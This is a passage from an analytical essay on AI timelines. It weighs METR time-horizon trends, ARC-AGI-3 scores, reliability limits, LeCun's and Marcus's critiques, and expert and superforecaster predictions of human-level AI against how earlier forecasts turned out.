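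These figures are hard to reconcile with a wait of lifetimes, at least for software. Going from tasks that take a 40-hour week to tasks that take a 2,000-hour working year requires between five and six doublings. That would take about 20 months if each doubling took 3.6 months, or a little over three years at METR's original doubling time of seven months. For it to take a lifetime of 80 years, the doubling time would have to lengthen to about 14 years, so progress could slow a great deal and still get there sooner. But a machine that could finish a year-long programming task would not necessarily match people at most intellectual work.

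### Unfamiliar problems

Developers can train models on programming tasks much like METR's, but ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, is meant to be unfamiliar. Systems are placed in small interactive environments, where they have to explore, infer the goal, work out how things behave, and plan. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the score compares the number of actions a system needs with the number people need. A system that reaches the goal after many wasted actions therefore gets less than full marks.

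People can solve all the environments in ARC-AGI-3. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra's score is from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. This harness is the fair basis for comparing developers. Astra scored 99.9 per cent on another harness, which used OpenAI's own methods for managing the information available to the model during the test.

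The gap between Astra's two scores suggests that much of its remaining trouble on the standard harness was in keeping track of what it had found out, and that ordinary software could help. The argument that networks lack the brain's ability to learn new things quickly was much weaker in September than in March, when someone could have cited 0.5 per cent against 100 as evidence for it. But the environments are still small and self-contained, and learning one falls far short of learning a job.

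### Reliability

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus's main objection to METR's chart is that succeeding half the time is useless for many jobs. He also points out that nobody has data for success rates of 95 or 99 per cent. Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50 per cent success, but only 3 hours 6 minutes at 80 per cent.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) offers a simple way to estimate how much shorter tasks must be for a system to complete them more reliably. If a system has the same small chance of failing in every minute of a task, its success rate halves with each fixed increase in task length. A system that succeeds half the time on 40-hour tasks would succeed a quarter of the time on 80-hour tasks. To succeed 99 per cent of the time, it would be limited to tasks of about 35 minutes, roughly one seventieth of 40 hours.

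A seventyfold gap amounts to about six doublings. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate, because the trends at 50 and 80 per cent reliability are very close. If so, the gap would add about two years at the recent pace, or three and a half at the original one. Marcus is right that nobody has shown this, and METR says that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would need many more tasks.

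Tests of everyday work give less reason for confidence. ShellBench gives AI agents personal tasks that involve emails, calendars, receipts and sometimes phishing attempts. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that GPT-6 Astra had the best score, but across three identical runs it succeeded every time on fewer than half the tasks. In one task, the agents overlooked the need to collect a child from school in 79.5 per cent of attempts.

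### Long and unstructured work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Each has clear instructions and a result that a program can check, and none requires working with other people. METR compares its timings to those of a new employee who doesn't know the project, and says that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks these problems are so serious that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He also complains that METR timed too few people and that its sample was biased.

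The complaint about timing affects the estimated horizons more than the trend. If every task took people half as long as METR thinks, every horizon would halve but the doubling time would stay the same. The tidiness of the tasks is a bigger problem. In the November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither job offers the quick, reliable rewards that reinforcement learning depends on.

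Companies have begun to publish figures from their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks that would take four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25 per cent of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

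In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used such data to argue that benchmarks mislead forecasters. He calculated an 80 per cent horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates that extend METR's trend are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. A constant gap of that size would delay a forecast by only about five doublings, but Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply.

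OpenAI's figures suggest that how fast agents are improving depends on the success rate required. Fitting METR's curve to these figures, using the geometric midpoint of each range of task lengths, gives a 50 per cent horizon that rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October. That is a doubling every five months, close to METR's trend. The 80 per cent horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. This calculation is rough because it uses two data points for each month and the 80 per cent values lie well outside the range of the data. But it fits the impression that agents are quickly getting better at hard research tasks while still failing unpredictably at easier ones.

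Horizons also differ between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in areas such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, but horizons of very different lengths. METR expects horizons across all valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. Physical skill still lags, as the robots that could not load a washing machine showed. All these tests score only what a system achieves, so they don't show whether it thinks as people do.

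### Current forecasts

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. Once it does, a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

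The forecasters' biggest reason for moving their dates earlier was a METR investigation at Anthropic, which estimated that AI progress there was about twice its historical rate, mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the forecasters were right to move their dates earlier but that some moved them too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent.

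The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May about artificial general intelligence (AGI). To count as AGI, a system on the market must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much as the professional.

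The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. These dates assume the panel will agree by 2100, so the overall forecasts are later. The experts' overall chance of agreement by 2050 is 40 per cent, half of the 80 per cent. If agreement comes before 2100, they give a 75 per cent chance that it comes by 2065, so their overall chance passes 50 per cent in the late 2050s.

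AI Impacts asked AI researchers in 2023 when unaided machines would outperform people at every possible task, if science continued without disruption. Their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of this by 2047. On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, the median forecast in July 2026 was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for a general system.

| Forecast | What must exist | Condition | Date |
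|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers that can replace the best human ones | No deliberate slowdown | 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system that passes several tests of language, mathematics and game-playing | None | 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system that also passes a harder conversation test and can assemble a model car | None | 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI that outperforms strong professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs, at limited cost | AGI arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
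| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | The same | The same | 2050 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines that outperform people at every task | No disruption to science | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines that could fully automate every occupation | No disruption to science | 2116 |

### How much of the spread comes from definitions

The medians in the last two rows of the table are 69 years apart, though they come from the same survey. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines outperform people at every task, they should be able to take over every occupation at about the same time. The researchers' answers evidently depended on how the question described the goal. A median of 2116 makes it about as likely as not that the goal won't be reached within a lifetime, which is a minority view if the median is 2047.

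Metaculus forecasts for the two kinds of AI are four years apart, and one of the requirements added for the more demanding kind is physical. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition excludes physical work but is strict about everything else. A system could outperform strong professionals at nearly all office jobs and still not meet the definition if it fell short in one occupation or cost six times as much as a person.

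Differences in definition can't explain the whole spread of forecasts. Automating all white-collar work is close to the institute's standard. Lifland and colleagues give it a 35 to 65 per cent chance of happening before 2028, but the median expert's answers imply only about 20 per cent by 2039. Part of the gap exists because the experts answered before METR's investigation at Anthropic, but most of it is probably a real disagreement about the pace of progress.

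Experts also disagree when they answer identical questions. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that roughly half of the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from differences between experts, and the other half comes from each expert's own uncertainty.

### How often forecasters mention the brain

These forecasters rarely cite differences between brains and machines in their published reasons. None of the six methods that Lifland and colleagues used in November 2026 starts from a quantity taken from the brain. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave four reasons for moving their forecasts to earlier dates. Three concerned METR's measurements, and the fourth was how impressive they found Opus 4.6.

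The critics don't base their arguments on neurons, evolution or the layout of chips either. Naam, Marcus and Witkin object to unreliable results and unrealistic tasks. This is partly because every definition in the table describes what a machine can do, so a difference from the brain matters only if it limits performance, and a forecaster can usually measure that limit directly.

### LeCun's case against language models

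Yann LeCun comes closest to the argument from difference. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist for many years. He argues that language models lack an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning and the ability to plan, all of which people and many animals have. In September 2026 he still held that such models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence, according to the French magazine Alliancy.

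One of LeCun's arguments is that text contains too little information for learning how the world works. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, the child has received some 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes alone, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model. Most of these bytes are repetitive, as in the earlier count of sensory data, but robots' slow progress at handling objects supports his argument as it applies to physical understanding.

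Another argument is that errors build up as a language model writes an answer one token at a time. If each token has a chance *e* of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays on course is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is one in a thousand, this is 37 per cent for 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01 per cent for 10,000. But many errors are recoverable. Models that reason at length often notice a mistake and go back, and they can use programming tools to detect when their code fails. The growth of METR's horizons would be very hard to explain if most errors were irrecoverable.

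Marcus interprets the same evidence differently. He thinks much of the recent progress came from adding conventional software, such as code interpreters and programs that check results, and he sees this as support for combining neural networks with explicit rules. He may be right, but in that case developers found and added part of what was missing within a few years, which makes a long delay less likely.

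LeCun's alternative to language models is a system that learns to make abstract predictions about the world, without filling in every detail, and uses them to plan. In October 2024 he said that getting such systems to work would take years, if not a decade. So even if he is right that language models are a dead end, his view supports a later date than the AI Futures Project's, but not a wait of lifetimes.

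### How earlier forecasts have turned out

Forecasts of human-level AI for future dates cannot be checked yet, but forecasters have also predicted intermediate steps. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters to predict the longest 80 per cent horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters, compared with a longest horizon of 1.5 hours at the time. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, so the rise that forecasters expected to take eight months was nearly complete within three weeks.

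The median expert also expected an 80 per cent horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. If the horizon doubles every four months, it will pass eight hours within six months of Mythos. The Forecasting Research Institute suggested in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

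Larger surveys have also moved toward earlier dates. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for machines that outperform people at every task came forward by 13 years, and the date for full automation of occupations came forward by 48 years. In the 2022 XPT tournament, the median superforecaster gave AGI a 1 per cent chance by 2030 and about a 20 per cent chance by 2050. The forecasts of the 2026 superforecasters implied about a 40 per cent chance by 2047. The two groups used different definitions, which may explain part of the increase.

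Some optimists expected progress too soon. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, made dozens of measurable predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75 per cent. At 75 per cent, a year of predicted progress takes 16 months. They were grading their own work, and other ways of averaging the results gave anything from 58 to 84 per cent, but across that range the error was months rather than decades.

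The group then erred in the opposite direction. In August 2026, even its most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. By the group's reading of METR's investigation, AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by at least that much by then. If METR's estimate is too high, the August forecast may have been better than it now looks.

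Individual forecasters have changed their minds repeatedly. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks people who have made several forecasts, because a group's average can shift just because different people join. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's programmers went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. Dates that move by more than a year in three months should have wide margins on both sides, including the early dates now attracting the most attention.
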